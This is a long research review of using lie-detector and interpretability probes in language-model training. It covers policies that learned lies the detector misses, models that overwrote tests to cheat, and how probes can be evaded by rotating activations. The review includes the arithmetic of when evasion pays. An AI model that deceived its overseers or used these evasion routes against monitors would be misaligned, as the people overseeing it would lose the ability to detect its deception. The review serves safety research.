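Suppose a policy lies without any idea of which lies the detector will catch. If the true positive rate is p, an average lie earns

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

A truthful response gets a reward of 1, so blind lying gets a higher average reward only when p, the detector's true positive rate, is below 1/3. At a true positive rate of 70%, the average reward for a blind lie is −0.1.

The policy doesn't receive these values directly. A reward model learns from the simulated choices and then scores the policy, which moves the break-even point only slightly. If the reward model can distinguish lies from truths but not detected lies from undetected ones, it learns the overall rate at which labellers prefer lies. This rate is 0.73(1 − p) + 0.12p, which exceeds one half when p is below about 0.38.

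Yet policies trained with one of the two algorithms, GRPO, lied more than 85% of the time at detector true positive rates up to roughly 70%. Lying without regard to the detector can't explain this, so these policies had probably learned which lies it misses. As with the disguised cheating programs, the incentive depends on how often the detector catches the policy's own lies. Lying earns more reward on average than honesty whenever it catches less than a third of them. When Cundy and Gleave applied the detector from training, with the same threshold, to the policies' answers, it missed nearly all the lies.

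When Cundy and Gleave looked closely at one conversation, the detector recognised lies in Russian and in verse, so it wasn't just matching familiar phrases. But it had weaknesses from the start. They also wrote a lie by hand that it scored at only 0.07 out of 1.

The same arithmetic shows why a developer might want such a detector anyway. Suppose that 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and that a detector trained on 300 lies catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of the truthful answers. Experts have to label 3,000 answers to find the 300 lies and another 15,000 that the detector flags. If they labelled 18,000 random answers instead, they would check only 15% of the lies, and a blind lie would earn 1.55 (the paper prints 1.475, but its formula gives 1.55). With the detector, a blind lie earns −0.4. For the same number of labels, the detector therefore makes honesty more rewarding than lying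 and random checks don't, provided that the policy doesn't learn to evade the detector.

### Learning from prewritten answers or from attempts

Before running either algorithm, Cundy and Gleave trained the model for one pass to imitate the preferred answers. They used the resulting model as the starting point and as the reference for the KL penalty.

DPO, the algorithm Lee and colleagues used on GPT-2, then trains the policy on the labelled pairs. The policy writes nothing during this training, and each question comes with a single lie that somebody else wrote. To learn which lies pass the detector, the policy would have to compare lies from different questions, which differ in many other ways too.

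GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning, so it lets the policy try its own answers. The policy writes eight answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. Suppose that six answers are truthful, one is a lie that the detector would catch and one is a lie that it would miss. If the reward model reproduces the labelling values exactly, the average is 0.875:

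| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Each of six truthful answers | 1 | +0.125 |
| Lie that the detector would catch | −1 | −1.875 |
| Lie that the detector would miss | 2 | +1.125 |

The update favours the undetected lie nine times as strongly as each truthful answer. The policy then produces similar lies more often in later groups, where it can try variations on them. Over a full run, Cundy and Gleave gave the policy 150,000 attempts.

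All this depends on the reward model recognising which lies the detector misses. It receives only the labellers' choices, not the detector's scores, and the labellers still choose the truth over an undetected lie 27% of the time. Undetected lies also become rarer as the detector improves. The 58,500 training pairs contain about 17,600 of them at a true positive rate of 70%, 2,900 at 95% and fewer than 600 at 99%.

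Cundy and Gleave tested the effect of a better reward model by training one on the values instead of the choices. With this model, policies became mostly honest only when the detector caught more than about 75% of lies. For the ordinary reward model, they report a threshold of about 60% in this comparison but between 70% and 75% elsewhere in the paper, so the size of the difference is unclear.

The stronger reward model could nearly always identify a lie, but it was much worse at identifying which lies the detector had missed. It correctly identified 55% of undetected lies when the detector's true positive rate was 70%, and 35% when the rate was 88%. Between those two settings, the policy's rate of lying fell from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's loss of accuracy fully explains such a steep fall. The break-even point may explain some of it, because once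 any one type of lie gets more reward than the truth on average, the policy can use that type everywhere.

### Detector, algorithm and KL penalty

Cundy and Gleave looked closely at three policies, with 100 test questions for each. The third and fourth columns below follow from the labelling formula, with the corrected figure of 12% for detected lies:

| Policy | Detector's true positive rate | Value of a blind lie | Share of pairs where labels prefer the lie | Policy's answers that were lies |
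|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |

The GRPO policies became much more honest than their labels favoured when the detector was sensitive, and much more deceptive than the labels favoured when it was weaker. DPO policies stayed closer to the labels. Their rate of lying rose gradually as the detector got worse but stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates.

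Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, since GRPO lets the policy try answers and learn from the rewards they receive. This is the most likely cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The GRPO runs also had a separate reward model and a small bonus for varied answers, and the DPO runs had neither. Training DPO on pairs of answers written by the policy itself would be a more direct test.

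The KL penalty also mattered, but mostly when the detector was mediocre. When the detector's true positive rate was about 68%, around 90% of the GRPO policy's answers were undetected lies if the penalty's weight β was below 0.05, and the share of lies fell towards zero as β rose. When the rate was about 91%, β made much less difference. With very little penalty, the answers became repetitive, whereas at the usual setting of 0.1 they were varied and fluent. Changing β had no significant effect on DPO.

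At that usual setting, the KL penalty can't by itself keep a policy honest in the long run. Under the optimal policy for KL-penalised training, an undetected lie's one-point reward advantage over the truth multiplies its odds by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the reference model writes one undetected lie for every 80 truthful answers, then with a perfect reward model and unlimited training, the policy would eventually write about 275 undetected lies for every truthful answer. At β = 0.5, it would write one for every 11 truthful answers.

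The honest GRPO policies at β = 0.1 were therefore far from the behaviour the labels rewarded most. Cundy and Gleave suggest that at a true positive rate of 90%, the policies were honest because the reward model failed to learn from the few undetected lies in its data. This honesty is fragile, because they warn that larger reward models may learn such exceptions from fewer examples. But larger models are also easier to probe. The detector's AUC rose from 98.1% on a model with one billion parameters to 99.5% on one with 70 billion. Policies with one, three and eight billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

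For the filtering model, these results mean that the generalisation coefficient R isn't a fixed property of a judge, since the same probe led to mostly honest or mostly evasive policies depending on settings the developer chose.

### What the scores still reveal

The detector's scores for the three policies' answers had quite different distributions. The answers of the GRPO policy trained at 95% scored much like the truthful answers in the dataset. Nearly all the answers of the policy trained at 57% scored below the training threshold, as one would expect of a policy that had learned to evade the detector. But many scored far higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would still flag many of the lies, though it would also raise more false alarms.

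The policy had apparently learned to score below the threshold rather than to resemble an honest answer in every respect the probe measures. That makes sense, because the labels depended only on which side of the threshold an answer fell. After training, a developer could check for a large group of answers with scores between those of typical truths and the threshold. Such a group would be a reason for suspicion but not proof. The DPO policy's answers also had raised scores, although 85% of them were truthful, and a lower threshold would have flagged many of those. Cundy and Gleave recommend an additional monitor that plays no part in the labelling.

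### A replication with larger models

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same organisation, repeated the experiment with five Llama models, from one billion to 405 billion parameters, and six smaller Qwen models. The researchers used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy moved about equally far from its reference model. A fixed penalty would have let some model sizes change more than others.

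As in the main result, sensitive detectors produced mostly honest policies. At a true positive rate of 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. This decline with size was robust at true positive rates of at least 80%, though the largest model had only one run.

Some of this improvement comes from how the models behaved before this training, when the smallest deceived the user in around 80% of the test conversations and the largest in fewer than 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two possible influences on the final policy: how strongly its reward model preferred undetected lies to the truth, and how often its reference model already told such lies. In most of their experiments, the two seemed to matter about equally. At true positive rates of 80% or less, larger reward models preferred undetected lies more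 strongly, which should have made larger policies worse, but their more honest reference models offset this. The analysis is correlational, because the study didn't vary the two influences separately.

Cundy and Gleave caution that their starting models had already been trained for honesty, and that other starting models might give different results. Even with that earlier training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lied in 22% of cases before they trained it, often when its instructions described somebody forcing it to lie.

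In the replication, lying increased more gradually as the detector got worse. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the main reasons are the different handling of the KL penalty and a reward model trained for two passes through the data instead of four. The method of counting lies also changed. Both studies used GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to decide which answers were deceptive. In the original study it agreed with the researchers on 91 of 100 answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave it stricter instructions and compared the two versions on 200 answers from each of several 8B models:

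| Model | Lies under the original instructions | Lies under the stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| Reference model | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| Policy trained at a true positive rate of 70% | 57.5% | 74.0% |

A person who couldn't see either verdict then labelled the answers on which the two versions disagreed, and for the trained policy agreed with the stricter instructions in 28 of 33 cases. The original study probably undercounted lies, most of all for the policy under pressure to deceive. The study's figures for honest policies, such as the 8% in the earlier table, may therefore also be too low.

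Both studies also tried a cheaper scheme without expert reviewers, in which every flagged answer gets −1 even if it is true. If the detector flags a share f of truthful answers, a truthful answer earns 1 − 2f on average. Cundy and Gleave saw more lying at true positive rates above 90%, where false alarms became common, and suggested that the false alarms had given the reward model extra information about the detector. This result was preliminary and depended heavily on one policy. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such increase, even with a detector that flagged about half of the truthful answers. Their finding is consistent with the incentives, since at f = 0.5 and p = 0.99 a truthful answer earns 0 on average and a blind lie earns −0.97.

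### Lies unlike those in the training data

A true positive rate describes the detector's performance on a particular collection of lies. To see how well detectors carry over to new material, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some on other datasets, including the honesty test MASK, and used them to label DolusChat. They set each threshold to catch 90% of DolusChat's lies. In their summary of the study, Hollinsworth and colleagues report how many truthful answers each detector then flagged:

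| Detector's training data | Llama (70 billion parameters) | Qwen (32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |

The policies ended up about as honest as with the original detector, but experts would have had to review a large share of Qwen's truthful answers, which removes most of the savings. A detector trained on other models' answers had a similar problem when it judged the policy's own. At high true positive rates, it flagged more than half of the 8B model's truthful answers.

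These thresholds assume that developers have enough labelled lies from the new material to set them, and another test suggests that developers might use the wrong lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two Llama models write their own deceptive answers. Most followed an explicit instruction to deceive, but some were spontaneous. The probe scored an instructed lie higher than the truthful answer to the same question in 90% to 100% of pairs. For spontaneous lies, it did so in only 53% to 72% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. At the threshold in use, it caught 9% of the 8B model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70B model's.

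If a detector caught so few of a policy's lies during training, an average lie would earn between 1.73 and 1.94, and the policy would not need to learn any evasion. But the samples of spontaneous lies were small, with 271 from one model and 122 from the other. Some of these lies also revealed the awkward fact almost as fully as the truthful answer, so it is debatable whether a detector should have flagged them. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. It does show that a 99% true positive rate on instructed or ready-made lies is a poor guide to how well a detector catches the milder lies that a model tells unprompted.

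### Changed answers, unmeasured representations

The detector read the original model's activations, not the policy's, and this is the most important limit on interpreting these experiments. During labelling, it scored ready-made answers. During evaluation, the researchers ran the policy's answers through a frozen copy of the original model and scored that copy's activations. The policy could therefore lower its score only by changing its answers.

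So the evasive policies had learned to give different answers. The experiments don't show that they had learned to hide a representation of lying, and the labels created no direct incentive to do so. Their activations may still have drifted, as they did in the probe runs by Wong and colleagues, but a low score from the original model can't show whether they did.

In their one experiment on the policy's internals, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a new probe on the policy's own activations, for the 8B and 70B Llama models, and recalculated the share of undetected lies. At every true positive rate, the result matched the original probe's within the normal variation between runs. So the original probe's reliance on a different model's activations had not made the share of undetected lies look lower than it was.

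This still leaves open what the policy represents when it tells an evasive lie. Like the old probe, the new one learned from the dataset's ready-made answers, not from the policy's own lies. Two probes can also miss the same number of lies without missing the same ones. A more informative experiment would label the policy's truthful and evasive answers, then train one probe on the policy's activations and another on the original model's activations for the same text. If both probes could separate the lies from the truths, the information would have been there all along in a form the first detector missed. If only the original model's probe could, training would have made the lies harder to recognise from the policy's activations.

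The setting is artificial in other ways too. Both studies trained policies only on DolusChat, and every comparison was between a truth and a lie, whereas real labellers often compare two honest answers of different quality. Cundy and Gleave point out that the main reason to keep cheap labellers is that they can tell a useful honest answer from a useless one, but DolusChat has no measure of usefulness. They expect the same three factors to matter on other datasets, though with different thresholds. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that their experiments included neither the long reasoning of current models nor rewards from automatically checkable tasks. The lies in DolusChat also always contradict something in the conversation, so a language model that read the whole conversation could catch them without access to activations. Neither study tested lies about information absent from the text,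 where a probe would have its greatest advantage.

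## Rewarding a model by its internal signals

The lie detector in those experiments influenced only the labels on a fixed dataset. A developer can also include a probe's score directly in the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google.

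Penalising hallucinations is expensive because it requires checking each claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro can check claims using web search, but Prasad and colleagues estimate that using it as the judge for 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000. Instead, they had Gemini label a set of examples and fitted probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. Calculating the rewards for the same 300 steps with these probes cost about $3,800.

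### From a claim to a reward

The model writes long answers to factual prompts, such as a request for a biography. One probe reads the activations token by token and marks where each checkable claim begins and ends. A second probe reads the activations across each marked claim and estimates the probability that the claim is false.

If that probability is high enough, the policy gets the claim back in a separate context and has to keep, retract or correct it. In one answer, the model had written that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, and the policy corrected this to seven times, always as a player. A retraction is easier than a correction because it only has to identify the doubtful claim and express uncertainty about it.

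Two more probes score the new text, one for corrections and one for retractions. Each estimates the probability that the text properly resolves the error. The reward is this probability multiplied by two grades that the original model writes, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. Because retracting is easier than correcting, Prasad and colleagues added a term that pushes the policy towards three corrections for every two retractions.

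During training, the reward probes are applied to a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. The same text therefore always gets the same probe score, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. The second term of the gradient is zero, and accidental drift in the policy's activations isn't rewarded either.

The changed text isn't always better, though. The lie-detector experiments also used a frozen reader, and some of the policies still learned to tell lies that it missed. Goodfire's probes make mistakes too. One failed correction in the paper got a probe score of 0.785, not far below the 0.941 for a successful one.

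A frozen copy also can't detect anything that only the policy represents. In the experiment with two models that denied having a hidden goal, the useful evidence was in the activations of the model that had the goal. A copy without the goal would have processed both denials almost identically. A frozen copy is better suited to detecting hallucinations, because the original model may already represent whether a claim about Babe Ruth is doubtful.

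### Where the 58% came from

On 999 held-out prompts, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Training accounts for only part of this. The system also inserts corrections into the answer while the model is still writing it, and chooses each one from 32 attempts with the help of the reward probes. Prasad and colleagues divided the reduction into three parts, in percentage points of the original number of hallucinations:

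| System | Policy makes fewer errors | Corrections in the text prevent later errors | Corrections resolve errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with corrections in the text | 0 | 25.9 | 5.0 | 30.9 |
| Trained policy, corrections kept out of the text | 10.0 | 0 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| Trained policy, with corrections in the text | 10.0 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 56.6 |
| The same, choosing from 32 attempts | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.5 | 58.0 |

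The largest part, 35 points, comes from how a correction affects what the model writes next. The model may avoid building on an error it has just corrected, or become more careful in general. The untrained model gets most of this benefit too. Part of the effect also comes from making fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64.

The 10-point improvement is the most relevant to what training changed, because it measures the policy writing without a monitor or corrections. The reward applied only to corrections and retractions in a separate context, so the improvement carried over to ordinary answers. The trained policy made 63.4 claims per answer and the original model 63.6, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs, so a loss of quality elsewhere seems unlikely.

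The detailed figures need some caution because they come from a table in the 11 February 2026 version of the paper, which still contained draft passages with missing numbers. *Features as Rewards*, the summary on Goodfire's website, gives the untrained model 24.9 points instead of 25.9, but both versions give the same headline figure of 58% and the same three parts. Gemini graded the final results with much the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels, so the evaluation could share some of the probes' errors, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

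Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico, a product for training and debugging models. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, the company announced a private beta of Silico together with a reproduction of this experiment.

### Do the probes still work afterwards?

The most important check tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained policy's activations. Prasad and colleagues had the policy write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose one, running them once on the frozen copy's activations and once on the policy's own. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were about the same, so the policy's activations still carried the information in the form the probes were trained to detect.

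This is direct evidence about representations, which most experiments on judges lack, but it comes from a single training run. In its summary, Goodfire concludes more broadly that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't support that comparison, because using the frozen copy removed any reward for changing representations. It shows that representations stay readable when training doesn't reward changing them, at least over 360 steps.

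The probes that find false claims also ran on the trained policy's activations, as they would have to in a product. When the text included corrections, 85% of the claims they flagged were false (precision), and they flagged 56% of the false claims (recall). The policy then corrected 22% of the false claims the probes caught and retracted 36%. Altogether, the system corrected or retracted about a third of the false claims that the trained policy still made.

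Another comparison tested whether Gemma's written grades could replace the probes. The original model wrote 256 responses to each hallucination, and the researchers selected among them using either the probes or Gemma's grades on a scale from 1 to 10. Selecting with the probes had a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model represents which responses are better but can't express this when asked.

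Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might not use such information. It may not reliably identify the task as one that calls for facts, since people also ask models for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the part of the network that checks a fact may have little connection to the part that writes the claim. But the comparison gives the probes an advantage, because they were trained on Gemini's labels and Gemma was not. Training Gemma to write grades using the same labels would show how much of the gap comes from the labels and how much from reading activations.

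### Reading the policy while it trains

Other researchers have used a probe on the policy's own activations in the reward, without differentiating through the probe. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) argues that this might work because reinforcement learning selects among the attempts that the policy already makes. If the probe is accurate, most attempts pass it because the policy didn't cheat, and only a few pass because something in the activations made the probe fail. Training should therefore reinforce honest work much faster than whatever fools the probe.

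The argument is stronger at the start of training than later. Suppose 16 of 32 attempts cheat, and the probe flags 15 of them and no honest ones. Only one of the 17 attempts it doesn't flag is a cheat. But once training has eliminated the kinds of cheating the probe catches, all the remaining cheating is the kind it misses. If honest attempts usually fail the tests, a cheating attempt that passes them gets the highest reward in the group.

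Early results were encouraging. *Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025) describes experiments in the programming environment that Wong and colleagues used. Each attempt the probe flagged lost the policy as much reward as a correct program earned. Cheating stayed at about 0% in all three runs, compared with 79% without intervention. When the researchers dropped flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them, one run in three ended in cheating.

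The probe was only about 80% accurate during the penalty runs, but it prevented cheating better than an artificial judge that was given the correct verdicts but reported the wrong one 10% of the time. One of the three runs with that judge ended in cheating. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected precursors of cheating. A simpler explanation is that accuracy was a poor measure here. These runs contained almost no cheating, so 80% accuracy mostly means that the probe flagged about one honest attempt in five as cheating. It is very weak evidence of how much cheating the probe would have caught.

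Wong and colleagues found that accurate detectors failed to prevent cheating in most runs. Judges that leak more signal that models can learn from suppressed cheating better, but models evaded them more often. They also found that adding easier problems can reduce cheating, as expected from the incentives.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used a probe that needs no examples of cheating. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming, with one sentence describing a shortcut and the other describing the job done properly. In one pair, a worker either closes support tickets to improve a metric or fixes the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction. The policy's activations, projected onto this direction, separated cheating programs from others with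 an AUC of 97%. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 51% to 57%.

In their programming task, a program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test, and the policy could overwrite the tests. The method that worked best multiplied the reward r of any attempt with an above-average shortcut score:

r′ = r (1 − α σ(z))

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the attempt's score exceeds the group's average, σ is the squeezing function from the verifier's loss, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For a successful cheat with z = 1, σ(z) is 0.73. At α = 1, its reward falls from 3.5 to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. At α = 2, it falls to −1.6. This probably explains why the cheating rate of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 84% to 25% when α was raised from 1 to 2.

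| Method | Cheating, Phi-4-mini | Cheating, Llama-3.2-3B | Problems solved honestly, Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 78.9% | 1.2% |
| Removing the direction while the policy writes | 72.3% | 53.4% | 6.1% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 23.6% | 8.1% |
| Reward reduced by the shortcut score | 24.9% | 15.1% | 12.0% |

Wu and Tang chose α by its results on Phi-4-mini, so the Llama figures are the fairer test. The paper says the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but that score would be identical for every attempt at a problem and would produce no penalty. The score presumably comes from the last token of the whole attempt.

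The pressure on representations depends on how the method compares attempts. When most attempts in a group cheat, those with below-average shortcut scores keep their full reward. The policy can therefore gain either by not cheating or by cheating with a lower score. Wu and Tang checked whether training had moved the shortcut direction and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, but the models they checked had trained without the penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning thus left the direction in place, even when the policy learned to cheat. The check did not test whether the direction moves when the reward depends on it.

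### Differentiating through the probe

A developer can also add the probe's score to the loss and let the gradient flow through the probe. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* predicts that this will fail. Cheating is a complicated behaviour that involves much of the network, while a linear probe reads a single direction. Rotating the activations slightly to evade the probe is therefore a much smaller change than learning not to cheat.

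The puzzle experiment by Fel and colleagues supports the first half of this prediction. The original probe stopped working only when training differentiated through it. But the policy also stopped opening the forbidden file, and a new probe could still read the activations.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, isolated the pressure on activations more completely, though that wasn't their aim. They trained Gemma-3-1B to predict toxic comments from the internet and added a penalty proportional to the toxicity a probe measured in its activations. Because the comments were fixed, the model could lower the penalty only by processing the same text differently.

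To see what probes could still read from the model after training, they tested the probe used in training, held-out probes, and new probes fitted afterward. They also ran DPO on pairs of answers chosen by either probes or an ordinary text classifier. The original model gave toxic answers to 22% or 23% of the test prompts.

| Training | Toxic answers | AUC, training probe | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
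|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, penalty through probes | 35% | 0.942–0.958 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by a classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The penalty hardly changed the model's behaviour, since the fall from 38% to 35% is only three answers out of 100. It reduced the training probes' accuracy only slightly, and by much less than in the puzzle experiment. However, AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Because the penalty applied to every comment, the model could have reduced it by lowering the score of all texts equally, without changing any AUC. Average scores before and after training would have helped to check for this.

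The DPO results look surprising because probes worked better on the models whose training pairs a probe had chosen. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer one answer over another encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. But the probe scored the original model's answers before training began and stayed fixed during training. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of texts, so nothing in it rewards activations that a probe can read. Each result also comes from a single run. In the classifier run, the new probes did worse than the old held-out ones even though they had learned from the trained model's own activations, which suggests a lot of noise.

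One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* would rank the two live arrangements in the opposite order. The commenter expects differentiating through a probe to mostly break that particular probe, and reinforcement learning to find changes that fool many probes at once. The puzzle experiment fits the first expectation. It shows no sign of the more general damage expected from reinforcement learning, since fresh probes worked equally well without the gradient.

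### A probe that keeps learning

If training makes a probe obsolete, the developer could keep training and fit a new probe every hundred steps. Neel Nanda, who wrote the post and co-authored several of the experiments above, worries more about this than about training against a fixed probe. He thinks researchers can probably still fit another probe after training against a fixed one, but that training against repeatedly refitted probes may produce models whose representations are hard to probe at all.

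Geometry shows why the pressure is different. Suppose the activations for honest and cheating programs form two round clouds whose centres are 4 units apart, with a spread of 1 unit in every direction. A linear probe along the line between the centres has an AUC of 0.998. If training rotates that line by 60 degrees, the centres are only 2 units apart along the old probe's direction, and its AUC falls to 0.92. At 90 degrees, its AUC is 0.5, which is chance. The centres are still 4 units apart in both cases, so a new probe would again have an AUC of 0.998.

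If the developer keeps refitting the probe, a rotation lowers the policy's score only until the next refit. A lasting reduction requires moving the clouds closer together or arranging them so that no straight line separates them. When the clouds are 1 unit apart, even the best linear probe has an AUC of only 0.76. The policy can also stop cheating, and refitting makes that a relatively better option because the easy alternative, rotation, no longer lasts. Nanda accepts that refitting would probably make the method more effective.

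A commenter objected that Nanda had given no reason to expect the worst outcome. The commenter argued that a model that has escaped one linear probe by moving to another linear representation will probably do the same again, and the next probe will find it. Nanda replied that refitting applies much more optimisation to "the property of being probeable". Neither offered measurements. The experiments by Fel and colleagues and by Wehner and Fritz don't resolve the disagreement, because they used fresh probes only to test the models, not to train them.

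The same commenter also proposes differentiating through the fitting of the probe. The probe's direction would then follow the activations, so rotating them wouldn't help the model evade the probe, even between refits. The main remaining way to evade it would be a nonlinear representation, which the commenter thinks would be harder for training to reach than an improvement in behaviour. A developer could also train the model to be easier to probe. One commenter on a related post mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model and a hallucination probe together, and the model became more cautious about its claims without any other training signal for caution.

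### Removing a concept during training

The last arrangement changes the activations directly. Concept ablation fine-tuning, from a 2025 paper that Nanda co-wrote, removes the directions of unwanted concepts from a model's activations during training, without needing a score or penalty.

If the formula from amnesic probing is used to remove the component of the activation h along the direction w, the later layers receive only the result, h′. Changing the component along w then can't change the loss, so the gradient at that layer doesn't push the model to rely on it. The network can still represent the concept in another direction, or compute it again in a later layer.

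Removing a concept is most promising when the training data fit more than one rule. Suppose a developer trains a model on programs with security flaws. The model could learn to write flawed code in this kind of task, or to be malicious in general. Both rules fit the examples. If the developer removes a direction for malice, the second rule becomes harder to use, and the model can easily learn the first instead.

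According to Nanda, an intervention has to be very robust when defeating it is the only way to do well on a task. When there is an acceptable alternative, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than the alternative is to learn. He reports that concept ablation fine-tuning "seems to somewhat work" on this principle. *Steering RL Training* also describes the technique as promising for training on fixed examples, but says that researchers know less about such interventions in reinforcement learning.

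The closest measurement in reinforcement learning comes from Wu and Tang. They removed any positive component along the shortcut direction while the policy wrote its attempts. This helped much less than using the same direction to reduce the reward. Phi-4-mini's cheating rate was 72% with the removal and 25% with the reduced reward. They think the network could work around the blocked direction. Training reinforced any cheating that survived the removal, because a successful cheat still earned the full reward of 3.5. The models also had few alternatives, since they could solve only a small share of the problems honestly.

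That scarcity affected cheating even without an intervention. Both models first tried to overwrite the tests and failed, then tried to solve the problems honestly, and later went back to cheating with more success. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update, both models returned to cheating sooner.

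### Whether to train on internals at all

The best-known rule against all of this comes from *The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025), which argues that developers should train only on an AI's output, not on the method that produced it or on the techniques used to analyse that method. Developers use that analysis to detect misbehaviour, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it, so they can no longer rely on the analysis when they most need it.

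His main evidence is OpenAI's experiment with training against a monitor of the chain of thought. A little of this training improved the model without making it cheat more, and the model learned to hide its cheating only with further training. Mowshowitz's explanation is that giving up a cheat is easier to learn than fooling the monitor, though fooling the monitor eventually brings more reward. The experiment monitored text, and his rule extends the result to activations by analogy. His rule would also cover indirect pressure, such as fixing a training task because a monitor found cheating in it.

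*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on this kind of training but leaves open whether developers should use it in leading models. Nanda argues that some goals are easier to specify through internals, such as acting for the right reasons, or not behaving well only because the model has noticed a test. He also thinks the purpose of the training matters, since training a coding model on its internals to write tidier programs seems much less likely to damage an audit for deception than training it on a deception probe. He doubts that interpretability is good enough yet for audits to depend on it, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

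The main objection comes from the commenter who expects developers to assume that bad behaviour is gone until somebody shows otherwise. The commenter argues that developers need a detector they have never trained on. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the chain of thought, and if they train on that, they can still check the activations. Once they train on the activations, they have no further signal to check.

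Nanda answered that outsiders could easily show when a method only hides the problem. He thinks this would persuade companies only if the damaged tool had been important, as the chain of thought is. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* adds that a developer can hold back some probes, such as those from other layers or other training data, and fit new ones afterwards. This helps only if the held-back probes have different weaknesses from those used in training. Monitors that read the chain of thought have more weaknesses in common, because none of them can catch a computation that no longer appears in the text. The post also argues that people lose less when a probe fails, since they could never read activations directly.

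Others would settle the conflict by timing. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* (2025) would allow training on interpretability only if no capabilities training happens during or after it, because capabilities training could bring the bad behaviour back in a less visible form. Developers would run safety evaluations on the version from before the interpretability training and trust the new version no more than the old one. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* would instead start near the beginning, while the model is less capable, in the hope that good motives learned early will last.

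How soon any of this matters depends partly on how much engineering and computing these methods require. Nanda expects leading companies to avoid them for now because they would complicate very delicate training systems, but another commenter thought adding them would take a few days. In *Steering RL Training*, storing the activations required five GPUs instead of the usual four and lengthened a run from about three hours to three and a half, but that was for a model with four billion parameters.

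Steven Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models but thinks a different design could avoid the problem. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) uses compassion as an example. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. The brain's reward must therefore depend on something inside a learned model of the world, much as a reward can depend on a probe. Yet people don't usually escape the feeling by ceasing to believe that the friend is suffering.

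He explains this by proposing that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong, and desires change in response to reward. The reward depends on the beliefs but can't directly change them, so learning doesn't push them into a form that the reward can't detect. In a language model, the same weights contain both, and a reward can change either.

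Goodfire's frozen copy achieves part of this separation, because training can't alter the network used to compute the reward. But the beliefs in that network are the copy's, and they stop developing when training starts. In Byrnes's design, the beliefs would be the agent's own and would keep improving through prediction.

Byrnes corrected his account within a week of Goodfire's paper appearing online. The belief system could already contain two plans for deceiving someone, one that sets off a deception probe and one that doesn't. If the agent happens to try the second, it gets a better reward and becomes more likely to repeat it. A plan that only partly avoids the probe could earn a partial reward and lead gradually to one that avoids it completely. The separation therefore stops reward from directly creating a hidden plan, but not from selecting one that prediction has already produced.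 Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the same training in a language model, where the reward can also change the beliefs.

A commenter suggested imitating the separation in language models by using a probe's reward to update only the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such weights, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable.
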